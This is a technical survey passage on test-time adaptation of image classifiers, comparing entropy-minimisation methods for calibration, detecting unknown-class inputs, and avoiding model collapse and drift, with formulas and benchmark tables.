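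Min-entropy sharpens uncertain predictions more strongly than ordinary entropy does. When two classes are equally likely, the ordinary entropy gradient is zero, but the min-entropy gradient on the logit chosen as the winner has a size of 0.5. The model therefore quickly becomes confident in its early guesses. In one comparison, the highest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 under supervised training to nearly 12.5 with pseudo-labels.

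Mishra and colleagues added a penalty on images whose two copies agree, which applies whenever the top logit exceeds another by more than a margin $m$:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_k \max\left(0, \; \max_j l_{i,j} - l_{i,k} - m\right)$$

The penalty reduced the ECE in all 18 combinations of method and dataset, and the classification error in 16 of them. For FreeMatch, one of the three methods, the ECE fell from 18.3% to 14.9% on CIFAR-100 with 200 labelled images. Extending the penalty to images whose copies disagreed made results worse, because the pseudo-label can correct the prediction on those images.

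The same pattern appears in test-time adaptation, which uses no labelled data. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images that all had the same kind of noise. The calibration error rose steadily and ended about three times as high as it began. Since the kind of noise never changed, the adaptation itself is the likely cause.

Entropy minimisation can make a model overconfident even when it improves accuracy. In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent reduced the classification error on ImageNet-C from 55.8% to 51.0% but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.3% to 12.6%. SAR, which filters out uncertain and unstable inputs, had an error of 45.2% and an ECE of 10.3%. The paper's own method did better than both, with an error of 39.2% and an ECE of 8.7%, but was still less well calibrated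 than the unadapted model. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that entropy minimisation raises confidence at every severity of corruption, and fastest at the highest severity, where predictions are least reliable.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. It compares CLIP before and after adaptation on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for standard classifiers, and separates out the images whose predicted class stayed the same, on which accuracy cannot change. The last two columns give the changes on those images in percentage points.

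| Adaptation method | Images with the same predicted class | Change in mean confidence | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | +12.9 | +10.5 |
| TPS | 65.9% | +29.7 | +20.3 |
| TDA | 89.9% | +8.8 | +8.6 |
| DPE | 61.2% | +29.5 | +19.2 |

These methods adjust the text prompt, the class prototypes or a store of past features. CLIP divides its features by their length before comparing them, so longer features can't be the cause of overconfidence here. Preventing feature growth removes one cause of overconfidence, but others can remain.

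*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) also found that entropy minimisation lowers entropy on both correct and incorrect predictions. It proposes an alternative that raises entropy on incorrect predictions while preserving confidence on correct ones.

A simpler repair leaves the adaptation alone and divides the logits by a temperature $T$ afterwards, which reverses the effect of lengthening. For each image whose entropy fell during adaptation, Jiang and colleagues choose the smallest $T \geq 1$ that restores the original entropy:

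$$H\left(\mathrm{softmax}(l^{\text{adapted}} / T)\right) = H\left(p^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The adapted model keeps its new class ranking but loses the extra confidence. Across five adaptation methods and 15 datasets, this correction had the lowest average ECE of those compared. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines temperature scaling with an average over several altered copies of each image. On variants of ImageNet, this reduced TPT's ECE from 11.9% to 5.4% and raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0%.

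### Confidence on unknown inputs

All of these calibration results concern inputs from known classes. A model can therefore have an ECE of zero and still assign a 97% probability to "horse" when shown a zebra, which is from an unknown class. Restoring the original entropy would not help if the model was already that confident before adaptation.

Direct measurements of confidence on unknown inputs are scarcer. Li and Shelhamer plotted the prediction entropies of several adapted models on CIFAR-10-C and corrupted images of house numbers. The distributions for known images looked much alike across methods, while those for unknown images differed, and UniEnt separated known from unknown images best. In another test, they placed two batches of unknown images between batches of known ones. The loss fell by an average of 0.018 on the unknown images and 0.004 on the known ones, which they take as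 a sign of growing confidence in wrong labels. This is weak evidence because both changes are small compared with their standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.26.

Restraining sharpening is not enough to make unknown inputs stand out. COME, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists among the safeguards for entropy minimisation, replaces the usual entropy with one based on a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities. When Hu and colleagues tested COME, its AUROC for detecting unknown inputs was 75.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 72.3% on CIFAR-100-C, clearly above Tent's. COME avoided much of Tent's damage to detection, but it did not improve on a model that only recomputed its normalisation statistics, without training any weights. That model scored 80.4% and 72.5%.

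### ROSETTA: controlling direction and length

ROSETTA keeps UniEnt's sharpening term and its term for varied predictions, and replaces the flattening term with two losses on features. For inputs flagged as known, the angular loss is

$$L_{\text{ang}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{known}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{known}} \left( 1 - \frac{\mu_{c_i} \cdot F(x_i)}{\lVert \mu_{c_i} \rVert \, \lVert F(x_i) \rVert} \right)$$

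where $c_i$ is the class assigned to input $i$ and $\mu_{c_i}$ is that class's prototype. The prototypes start as the classifier's weight vectors and slowly follow the features of inputs flagged as known. Lengthening a feature vector has no effect on this loss, so the model can reduce it only by turning the features towards the prototype. For inputs flagged as unknown, ROSETTA penalises the sum of the absolute feature values:

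$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{unknown}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unknown}} \lVert F(x_i) \rVert_1$$

The total adds these two losses to the sharpening and variety terms with weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

The length penalty closely resembles the 2018 Objectosphere loss, but it uses guessed flags instead of true labels. The penalty also flattens predictions indirectly, because features near zero give nearly equal logits when the bias terms are small. One advantage over the entropy term is that the penalty's gradient with respect to the features doesn't shrink when the model is confident. If the model labels a zebra "horse" with 99.97% confidence, the entropy gradient almost vanishes, but the penalty reduces every positive feature at the same rate as it would for any other prediction.

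The penalty can change a feature vector's direction as well as shorten it. For example, subtracting 0.5 from each entry of (3, 1) gives (2.5, 0.5), which points in a different direction. A dog wrongly flagged as unknown could therefore get a different label, whereas shortening alone would preserve the class ranking and only lower the confidence.

In their ablation, Zhao and colleagues add the parts one at a time. Each cell gives accuracy and then AUROC, in percent, and the last row repeats UniEnt's result for comparison.

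| Loss | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.4 / 65.4 | 54.7 / 65.0 |
| Sharpening on known flags only, with variety term | 85.0 / 81.8 | 59.3 / 86.1 |
| Adding the angular loss | 85.7 / 85.6 | 60.9 / 86.0 |
| Adding the length penalty (full ROSETTA) | 84.3 / 93.8 | 59.2 / 91.8 |
| UniEnt | 84.3 / 92.3 | 59.1 / 89.3 |

The angular loss mainly helps accuracy. It raises AUROC on CIFAR-10-C but not on CIFAR-100-C, which supports the feature-growth account less strongly than one might expect. The length penalty achieves most of what flattening achieves in UniEnt, adding 8 and 6 points of AUROC.

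Adding the penalty similarly lowers accuracy, by 1.3 and 1.7 points. This ablation by Zhao and colleagues shows that ROSETTA still has a trade-off between classification and detection, although they present it as separating the two and report that accuracy holds steady as the weight of the detection losses grows. The angular loss adds about as much accuracy as the penalty removes on CIFAR-100-C, but only about half as much on CIFAR-10-C.

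ROSETTA's gains over UniEnt are modest. On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA had 48.0% accuracy and 57.4% AUROC, compared with 47.5% and 56.3% for UniEnt, and FPR95 stayed at 95%. When Zhao and colleagues built the losses on OSTTA rather than Tent, UniEnt+ had the higher AUROC on both CIFAR datasets, by 1.3 and 2.4 points. Adding ROSETTA to AEO, the method for video and sound, worked better, raising average AUROC over four tests from 72.4% to 75.4% and average accuracy by about a point.

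Dropping the flattening term helps most when the test data contains no unknown images. In that setting, ROSETTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 47.0%, compared with 44.5% for UniEnt and 45.9% for Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 84.0%, still below Tent's 85.9%.

Hu and colleagues got much lower results from ROSETTA when they ran it themselves. Its AUROC was 85.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 92.2% for UniEnt, and 87.0% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 88.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, ROSETTA scored higher than UniEnt, with 65.6% against 61.8% using a ResNet-50 and 48.8% against 46.9% using a vision transformer. The CIFAR-10-C figure is close to the ablation's result without the length penalty, so the penalty weight may have been too low for this set-up. Their smaller batches may also have contributed.

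The penalty's premise that unknown inputs naturally have shorter features does not always hold either. Zhao and colleagues found that at the start of adaptation, damaged images of known classes had shorter features than unknown images, and they could not explain why. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, using feature length alone as the rejection score gave an AUROC of 48.3% on the first type of damage, slightly worse than guessing, and about 71% on the last two. ROSETTA therefore has to create the length difference it relies on, using flags that are often wrong.

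### A yes-or-no decision for each class

Softmax probabilities over the known classes must sum to one, so sharpening a prediction shifts probability toward some of those classes even when the input belongs to none of them. If each class instead has its own yes-or-no classifier, sharpening can also make the model more certain that the input belongs to none of the classes.

Saito and Saenko (2021), in *OVANet*, used this idea for domain adaptation with labelled training images. OVANet has an ordinary classifier to choose the most likely class and a separate classifier for each class to decide whether to accept the input. Let $q_j(x)$ be the probability that the classifier for class $j$ gives to "yes". For a labelled image of class $y$, the loss on these classifiers is

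$$L_{\text{ova}} = -\log q_y(x) - \min_{j \neq y} \log\left(1 - q_j(x)\right)$$

The second term trains only the classifier for the wrong class that scores highest on the image. The "dog" classifier learns more from a cat image than from a turtle image, and Saito and Saenko expected training on such close cases to put the boundary where it would also exclude new classes.

On unlabelled images, OVANet minimises the average entropy of the yes-or-no classifiers, with no flattening term. If the "horse" classifier gives a zebra a 40% chance of being a horse, sharpening moves it towards a firm "no", and if it gives 60%, towards a firm "yes". The result still depends on the starting prediction, but the loss can reinforce a correct answer, which here is "no". Safaei and colleagues, by contrast, trained such classifiers to stay at 50% on images known to be outliers.

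The entropy term raised OVANet's average H-score on the Office dataset from 77.9% to 86.5% when some classes were missing and some were new, compared with 80.3% for DANCE. On DomainNet, moving from photographs to paintings, OVANet rejected 74.4% of unknown images with the term, up from 57.8% without it, but AUROC rose only from 67.2% to 67.6%. Most of that change therefore came from moving scores across the threshold, not from better separating known and unknown images. Before any sharpening, OVANet's yes-or-no scores separated the two groups about as well as ordinary softmax entropy did in that test, with AUROCs of 67.3% and 66.8%, so OVANet's main advantage there was that training had already set its threshold.

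In 2026, Li and Shelhamer tried a lighter version that kept one classifier and replaced softmax with a sigmoid, $\sigma(l_k) = 1/(1 + e^{-l_k})$. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the two sets of logits from the beginning, (4.6, 0, 0, 0) and (−5.4, −10, −10, −10), but the sigmoid gives the top class 0.99 in the first case and 0.004 in the second.

The sigmoid also changes the effect of longer features. Suppose an unknown input has the logits (−1, −3, −3, −3). Doubling them raises the top softmax probability from 0.71 to 0.95 but lowers the top sigmoid score from 0.27 to 0.12. With the sigmoid, longer features therefore make the rejection of this input more confident, but they still raise confidence in a known class when an unknown input has a positive logit for it.

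Li and Shelhamer first retrained the network's last layer on the original training data, which left accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at 93.9%. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 89.3%. They then ran Tent on the sigmoid outputs, with no filter or flattening term. Each table cell gives accuracy, then AUROC, with CIFAR-10-C as the known set.

| Method | House numbers unknown | CIFAR-100-C unknown |
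|---|---|---|
| Source model, softmax | 81.7 / 77.9 | 81.7 / 77.6 |
| Source model, sigmoid | 81.5 / 80.6 | 81.5 / 78.4 |
| Tent, softmax | 85.3 / 70.0 | 87.2 / 77.0 |
| Tent, sigmoid | 85.1 / 83.0 | 86.1 / 81.4 |
| UniEnt | 84.6 / 87.2 | 85.6 / 81.5 |

Tent makes detection worse than in the unadapted model when the output is a softmax, but better when it is a sigmoid, even though it sharpens the predictions on every unknown image. UniEnt still does better on house numbers, but on the more realistic CIFAR-100-C images, Tent with the sigmoid matches UniEnt's AUROC and has a better FPR95 (74.9% against 79.4%). Much of the harm from sharpening predictions on unknown inputs therefore comes from the softmax output.

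Entropy is a poor rejection score for this model, however. Sigmoid entropy is low both when one class scores near 1 and the rest near 0, and when every class scores near 0. With house numbers as the unknown set, the average of known and unknown accuracy at the best entropy threshold was 61.4%, below the 65.0% for ordinary Tent. Using the top score instead raised this average to 74.8%, compared with 77.5% for UniEnt. Anyone using a model trained this way would have to replace the entropy threshold that the flattening loss was designed for.

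The results did not carry over to larger label sets. On ImageNet-C with half the images unknown, Tent with the sigmoid had an accuracy of 7.0% and an AUROC of 45.2%, while UniEnt had 35.5% and 50.1%. On artistic images from ImageNet-R, the sigmoid raised Tent's AUROC from 51.4% to 56.6%, compared with UniEnt's 39.2%, but lowered its accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%. Li and Shelhamer did not study whether the sigmoid improves calibration, so its effect on confidence in wrong known-class answers is still unknown.

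### Prototypes and a second measure of uncertainty

UAPA, the method of Hu and colleagues, keeps the flattening term but relies less on entropy alone.

Its flags combine two scores. The first is UniEnt's comparison between the frozen source model's features and the class weight vectors. The second comes from the adapting model's logits:

$$U(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} \left( \mathrm{softplus}(l_c) + 1 \right)}$$

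Softplus, $\log(1 + e^l)$, is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative logits and close to $l$ for large positive ones. Unlike softmax entropy, $U$ depends on the overall level of the logits. It is about 0.37 for (4.6, 0, 0, 0) and almost 1 when every logit is 10 lower, at (−5.4, −10, −10, −10).

Feature growth still affects this score. In the example above, doubling the zebra's feature length from 5 to 10 lowers $U$ from 0.38 to 0.26, just as more evidence would. UAPA rescales the scores within each batch to run from 0 to 1, which should remove much of the effect of growth that all inputs share. Hu and colleagues caution that $U$ is not a calibrated estimate of uncertainty.

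UAPA then builds a prototype for each class from the features of inputs flagged as known, and updates it every ten batches that contain such inputs. For an input flagged as known with predicted class $c$, it adds the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(F(x), \mu_c)/\tau_0}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(F(x), \mu_j)/\tau_0}}$$

where $\tau_0 = 0.1$ controls how strongly differences in angle count. For inputs flagged as unknown, it penalises the largest cosine with any prototype. Both losses ignore feature length. The entropy terms remain, so nothing in UAPA directly stops the growth that Zhao and colleagues describe.

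On CIFAR data with house numbers, UAPA had the best detection scores of the methods Hu and colleagues compared. FPR95 fell from 37.3% with UniEnt to 13.6% with UAPA on CIFAR-10-C, and from 57.2% to 27.6% on CIFAR-100-C, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The new flagging rule accounts for little of this improvement. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with a UniEnt-style mixture, average AUROC over the two datasets fell only from 94.7% to 94.0%. The losses on feature directions matter more, and leaving the prototypes fixed lowered the average to 90.2%.

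With a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet-C, UAPA's AUROC was 52.9%, almost the same as Tent's 52.7%. When the unknown classes came from the same CIFAR datasets as the known ones, UAPA had the highest AUROC, 64.3%, about two points above UniEnt, but its FPR95 was slightly worse, at 88.0% against 86.7%. ROSETTA's AUROC in that test was 61.4%, below the 62.1% of a model that only recomputed its normalisation statistics.

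## Collapse and drift during long adaptation

A model that labels every image "horse" with complete certainty has zero entropy on every input. No model can have lower entropy, so a loss that only sharpens predictions is the same for this model as for one that labels every animal correctly with equal certainty. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ZeroSiam* that filtering does not remove this useless solution. EATA and SAR skip uncertain inputs, but a model can still bring the entropy of the remaining ones to zero by confidently putting them all in one class.

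The flattening term keeps collapse from minimizing the loss, as long as the flags stay the same. In the earlier batch of 128, 64 inputs were flagged known and 16 unknown. The model that always answers "horse" has a COMET loss of 0, while a model that is certain on the inputs flagged known and uniform on those flagged unknown reaches −0.125. But COMET's flags come from a teacher that follows the adapting model. Once the teacher also predicts "horse" with certainty for every input, it flags every input as known, the flattening term vanishes, and 0 becomes the lowest possible loss. UniEnt takes its flags from the frozen source model, so its flattening term remains after a collapse.

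### How a bias grows into a collapse

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) traced the start of collapse by comparing how often a model predicted each class before and after entropy minimisation. One network, trained on tissue images from a single hospital, labelled images from other hospitals as normal or tumour. Another, trained on ImageNet, labelled foggy photographs.

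| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Entropy minimisation corrected the mild bias in the first row but turned the two strong biases into collapse. Nielen and colleagues attribute this to where the features lie. The classifier stays fixed, but fog moves images of many classes into the region that the classifier labels "geyser", perhaps because fog looks like steam. Images that lie close together in feature space receive similar gradients, so sharpening pulls the whole mixed group further into that region, and the next update starts from a stronger bias. COMET also trains the classifier, so with COMET the region itself could grow.

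*CAMA* (2026) proves a related result for vision-language models. Once every input in a batch has the same top class, lowering the entropy loss raises that class's share of the average prediction. This is because a prediction's entropy is at least $-\log p$, where $p$ is its top probability, so a mean entropy of $L$ implies an average share of at least $e^{-L}$. At $L = 0.1$, that class has at least 90% of the average prediction.

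### The failure of SHOT-P

The 2024 tests of the mixture-based method include a probable case of collapse. Schlachter and colleagues compared the method with SHOT, which *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced. SHOT combines pseudo-labels with an information maximisation loss, which sharpens each prediction and rewards variety across predictions. SHOT-P, the version for partial-set shifts, omits the reward for variety.

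SHOT-P averaged 5.0% accuracy in the partial-set tests on DomainNet, compared with 26.3% for the source model. It failed on 11 of the 12 domain pairs and outperformed the source model only when adapting from clip art to photographs (37.1% compared with 31.3%). Schlachter and colleagues suspect that entropy minimisation reached the trivial solution because the variety term was missing.

The scores fit this suspicion. Accuracy was below 1% on five pairs, and a model that gave every input the same answer would score about 0.5% on 200 equally common classes. SHOT-O, the version for data with new classes, also did much better when Schlachter and Yang later ran it on partial-set sequences of the same DomainNet styles, averaging 35.3% against 26.3% for the source model. However, the two versions were designed for different category shifts, so the variety term may not be the only relevant difference.

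Leaving out the variety term does not always cause collapse either. Without it, SHOT-P scored 35.6% on VisDA-C, twice the source model's 17.1%, and beat the source model for all four training styles of Office-Home. COMET-P also has no variety term, yet it averaged 36.2% in the DomainNet tests where SHOT-P failed. Its contrastive loss, its unflagged middle band and the small weight on its entropy loss may all have helped prevent collapse.

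### Raising the entropy of the average prediction

The usual remedy is the term that SHOT-P lacks. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the loss becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i) - \lambda H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$$

The longer paper on SHOT, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020), describes the aim as outputs that are "individually certain and globally diverse". UniEnt uses the same loss term alongside those that sharpen and flatten predictions.

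Raising the entropy of the average prediction is different from raising the entropy of each prediction. Suppose a batch contains one cat and one dog, and the model knows only these two classes. The table gives normalised entropies and the loss for two values of $\lambda$.

| Predictions (cat, dog) | Mean entropy | Entropy of the average | Loss, $\lambda = 1$ | Loss, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
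| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Flattening each prediction leads to the last row, where neither image's prediction favors any class. The loss with the average term is lowest in the middle row, where the predictions are confident but differ between the two images. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is never above zero, because the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Any model that gives the same output for all inputs has a loss of exactly zero, the worst possible value. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a value Gao and colleagues used, the penalty for collapse is weaker, but the middle row still has the lowest loss.

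The term rewards varied predictions whether or not they are correct. Swapping the two labels in the middle row would leave the loss unchanged. If the batch contained two dogs, calling one of them a cat would lower the loss. A partial-set shift causes the same problem on a larger scale, since the term rewards predictions of classes that never occur.

Batch size also matters because a batch of 64 certain predictions covers at most 64 classes. With 1,000 classes, the normalised entropy of the average prediction then cannot exceed 0.60, and the model can raise it further only by making individual predictions less certain.

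Hu and colleagues tested an extreme case on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where every image in a batch belonged to one class. Tent's accuracy fell to 14.9%, from 22.1% without adaptation. UniEnt reached 22.6%, so its variety term did not cause a similar drop, but adaptation brought almost no benefit. FPR95 was between 94% and 97% for every method, including Hu and colleagues' own.

### Other defences against collapse

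Early safeguards limited the updates. EATA (2022) added a penalty that keeps the model from forgetting what it learned in training. SAR (2023) steers the weights towards regions where small changes to them barely affect the loss, so that noisy gradients do less damage.

Nielen and colleagues address the bias directly with a method called DSBR. It keeps a running estimate $\hat P(k)$ of how often the model predicts class $k$, and divides each input's entropy by $K \hat P(k)$ for its predicted class. In the fog example, with 1,000 classes, a "geyser" prediction would have a weight of about 0.004, while one for a class with a 0.1% share would have a weight of 1. This stops the dominant class from controlling the update. The trivial solution still has zero loss, because any weight times zero is zero, but the model is less likely to move towards it.

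On the fog images, DSBR removed the initial bias after about 400 batches. In the hospital tests, Tent fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on many pairs of hospitals, while DSBR never fell that low. On ImageNet-C, DSBR raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 31.4% to 49.7%, while Tent reached 32.2% and SAR 36.7%. DSBR works less well when images arrive in class order, because it then gives a low weight to a class that is common at the moment. In that test, DSBR's default setting raised a vision transformer's accuracy only from 39.8% to 42.2%, but a running estimate that updated more slowly raised it to 56.2%.

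ZeroSiam, which Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, changes the network instead. It computes two predictions from the same features. The target prediction $p^r$ comes from the classifier as usual. For the online prediction $p^o$, the features first pass through an additional linear layer, which starts out changing nothing. The loss is

$$L = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

where $D$ is the sum of the two KL divergences between the predictions, and training treats $p^r$ as a constant. According to Chen and colleagues, the additional layer quickly picks up simple shortcuts, such as favouring one class. This separates the two predictions, and the divergence then penalises the shortcut.

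Their claim that this design rules out constant predictions as minima is wrong. If both predictions put all the probability on "horse", the entropy and the divergence are both zero, so this useless solution has the lowest possible loss. Their theorem that entropy stays above some positive level depends on assumptions about how training proceeds, so the protection comes from the path that training takes, as it does with DSBR.

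The protection worked well in the experiments. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over five networks. For the last column, Chen and colleagues adapted the models only to images that the source model had misclassified, then tested them on all images.

| Method | Shuffled images | Images in class order | Mixed types of damage | Adapted to misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
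| Tent | 33.5 | 30.9 | 14.3 | 21.7 |
| SAR | 38.0 | 38.8 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| EATA | 47.5 | 40.7 | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| COME | 43.0 | 42.5 | 34.4 | 33.6 |
| ZeroSiam | 50.1 | 52.9 | 44.2 | 52.0 |

Breaking the symmetry matters more than what the extra layer learns. With a vision transformer and images sorted by class, a fixed random layer raised accuracy from Tent's 47.3% to 60.7%, and a trained layer raised it to 64.1%.

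All of these images belong to known classes. In the test closest to unknown inputs, models adapted to pure random noise before receiving foggy images. The accuracy of CETA, another entropy-based method, fell from 67.3% to 27.2% after the noise, while ZeroSiam stayed at about 72%. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether ZeroSiam can reject unknown classes.

### When known inputs turn into unknown ones

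Flattening also has a useless optimum. COMET's loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every input is flagged as unknown and given a uniform prediction, while perfect separation of known and unknown inputs gives only −0.5 if half of the inputs are really unknown. The variety term does not prevent this, because uniform predictions also have a uniform average.

Flattening a model's predictions on a few sketched dogs can get similar sketches flagged as unknown too, and this feedback can push the model towards rejecting almost everything. A cross-entropy model in the earlier simulation also came to reject almost everything, but its flags were fixed, so feedback cannot have caused this.

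The best evidence for this feedback comes from Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*. They mixed CIFAR-100-C with an equal number of corrupted texture images as the unknown class, and adapted a model to 15 types of corruption in turn, with 100 batches of each and no resets. They tracked the share of known images that each rule wrongly flagged as unknown, which led the loss to flatten the predictions on those images.

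UniEnt's filter wrongly flagged more than half of the known images as unknown. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the filter's use of the frozen source model, which has not adapted to the new domain, so corrupted images match the original class prototypes poorly.

They next took the flags from the adapting model, sharpening predictions with a normalised entropy below 0.4 and flattening the rest. This filter was accurate for about 300 batches, or three types of damage. After that, it sent more and more known images to the flattening term, and the model's performance fell sharply. Harder types of damage cannot fully explain this, because flags from a mean teacher remained much more stable on the same images.

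In the first 300 batches, the mean teacher's flags were less accurate than the adapting model's and varied considerably in accuracy between types of damage. The teacher averages over past domains, so it adjusts slowly to the current one.

### Combining two filters

Lee and colleagues' remedy requires agreement before it flattens anything. Let $H_i$ be the adapting model's entropy on input $i$, $\tilde H_i$ the teacher's, and $\tau$ the threshold. The loss is

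$$L = \sum_{H_i < \tau} e^{\tau - \tilde H_i} H_i \; - \; \alpha \sum_{H_i \geq \tau,\; \tilde H_i \geq \tau} H_i$$

If the adapting model is confident, the loss sharpens its prediction, with a weight that depends on the teacher's confidence. With 100 classes, this weight ranges from 6.3 when the teacher is certain to 0.06 when its prediction is uniform. If both models are uncertain, the loss flattens the prediction. If only the adapting model is uncertain, the input has no effect. A sudden rise in the adapting model's entropy therefore can't start the feedback until the teacher's entropy has also risen.

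The final label comes from a weighted average of the logits of the adapting model, the teacher and the source model. More confident models get slightly larger weights. If the three models' top probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are about 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32.

The ablation used CIFAR-100-C, with corrupted house numbers as the unknown images. Lee and colleagues' "H-score" is the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC, so it is not comparable with the Stuttgart group's H-score.

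| Source of the flags | Accuracy | AUROC | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, sharpening everything | 20.8 | 67.7 | 31.8 |
| Adapting model | 26.3 | 83.0 | 39.9 |
| Teacher | 55.8 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| Both | 58.3 | 97.6 | 73.0 |
| Both, with combined prediction | 62.6 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| UniEnt, for comparison | 59.2 | 88.9 | 71.1 |

When the adapting model alone flagged unknown inputs, accuracy was half of the source model's 53.3%. UniEnt did far better with a frozen filter. Stable flags therefore seem to matter more in a long run than initially accurate ones.

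Most of the improvement over the adapting model's own flags comes from the teacher. The second filter adds 2.5 points of accuracy, which still leaves accuracy slightly below UniEnt's. The combined prediction raises it above UniEnt's, but part of that prediction comes from a source model that never learned from unknown images. The better filter mainly improves detection.

The speed of the failure probably depends on the training settings. Tent scored only 20.8% here, whereas Gao and colleagues measured 54.7% with the same datasets and type of network. Overly large updates could explain the low score and would also speed up the feedback from the adapting model's flags. The figure of 300 batches is therefore unlikely to carry over to other systems.

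With textures as the unknown images, the full method reached 62.8% accuracy and 94.5% AUROC on CIFAR-100-C, while UniEnt reached 57.0% and 73.9%. On ImageNet-C, the full method reached 48.0% and 82.9%, while UniEnt reached 44.5% and 64.0%. The source model's AUROC on ImageNet-C was 71.6%, so adapting with UniEnt made detection worse.

Other tests support using flattening cautiously. On ImageNet-C with textures, flattening the disputed inputs at a reduced weight, instead of leaving them out, lowered the harmonic mean from 60.8% to 55.5%. Performance was stable when the teacher changed slowly, keeping at least 99.9% of its weights at each update, and poor when it kept less, but in COMET's test on a single domain the teacher's rate of change had hardly mattered.

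Lee and colleagues also varied the ratio of unknown to known images from 0.25 to 1.75. On CIFAR-100-C with house numbers as the unknown images, AUROC stayed between 94.7% and 97.6%. They did not test a stream without unknown images, where every input that gets uncertain predictions from both models would be a known one.

### Limiting drift in GMM-COMET

Even without fully collapsing, a model can drift so far that its stored knowledge goes out of date. OWTTT, which keeps a pool of reference vectors, averaged an H-score of 44.3% in the open-set tests on single pairs of DomainNet styles. When Schlachter and Yang ran it through the same styles in sequence, it averaged 39.1%, below the source model's 43.6%. They attribute the drop to reference vectors that no longer matched the current domain, particularly those for unknown classes.

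GMM-COMET limits drift with two consistency losses. Let $F$ be the feature vector from the student, $F_0$ the one from the source model and $\tilde F$ the one from the teacher:

$$L_{\text{source}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert F(x_i) - F_0(x_i) \rVert, \qquad L_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert F(x_i) - \tilde F(x_i) \rVert$$

The first loss keeps the student's features near a fixed point, and the second keeps them near a point that slowly follows the student. Schlachter and Yang weighted the two losses 2 and 1 on DomainNet and CIFAR-100-C, and 5 and 2 on CIFAR-10-C, where the source model was already strong. The distances are not squared, so each loss pulls with the same strength however far the features have moved. Strong gradients from the other losses can still overcome that pull.

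In the partial-set test on CIFAR-100-C, using both losses improved accuracy by nearly 3%. On DomainNet, removing them changed little or nothing. Schlachter and Yang attribute the difference to the domain changing much more often on CIFAR-100-C. Averaging the student's and the teacher's predictions helped in every test, and again helped most on CIFAR-100-C.

These gains show that the consistency losses help on rapidly changing data. They do not show that the losses prevent collapse, because GMM-COMET did not collapse without them either. Both losses act only on the features, so neither loss would change if the classifier drifted towards one class.
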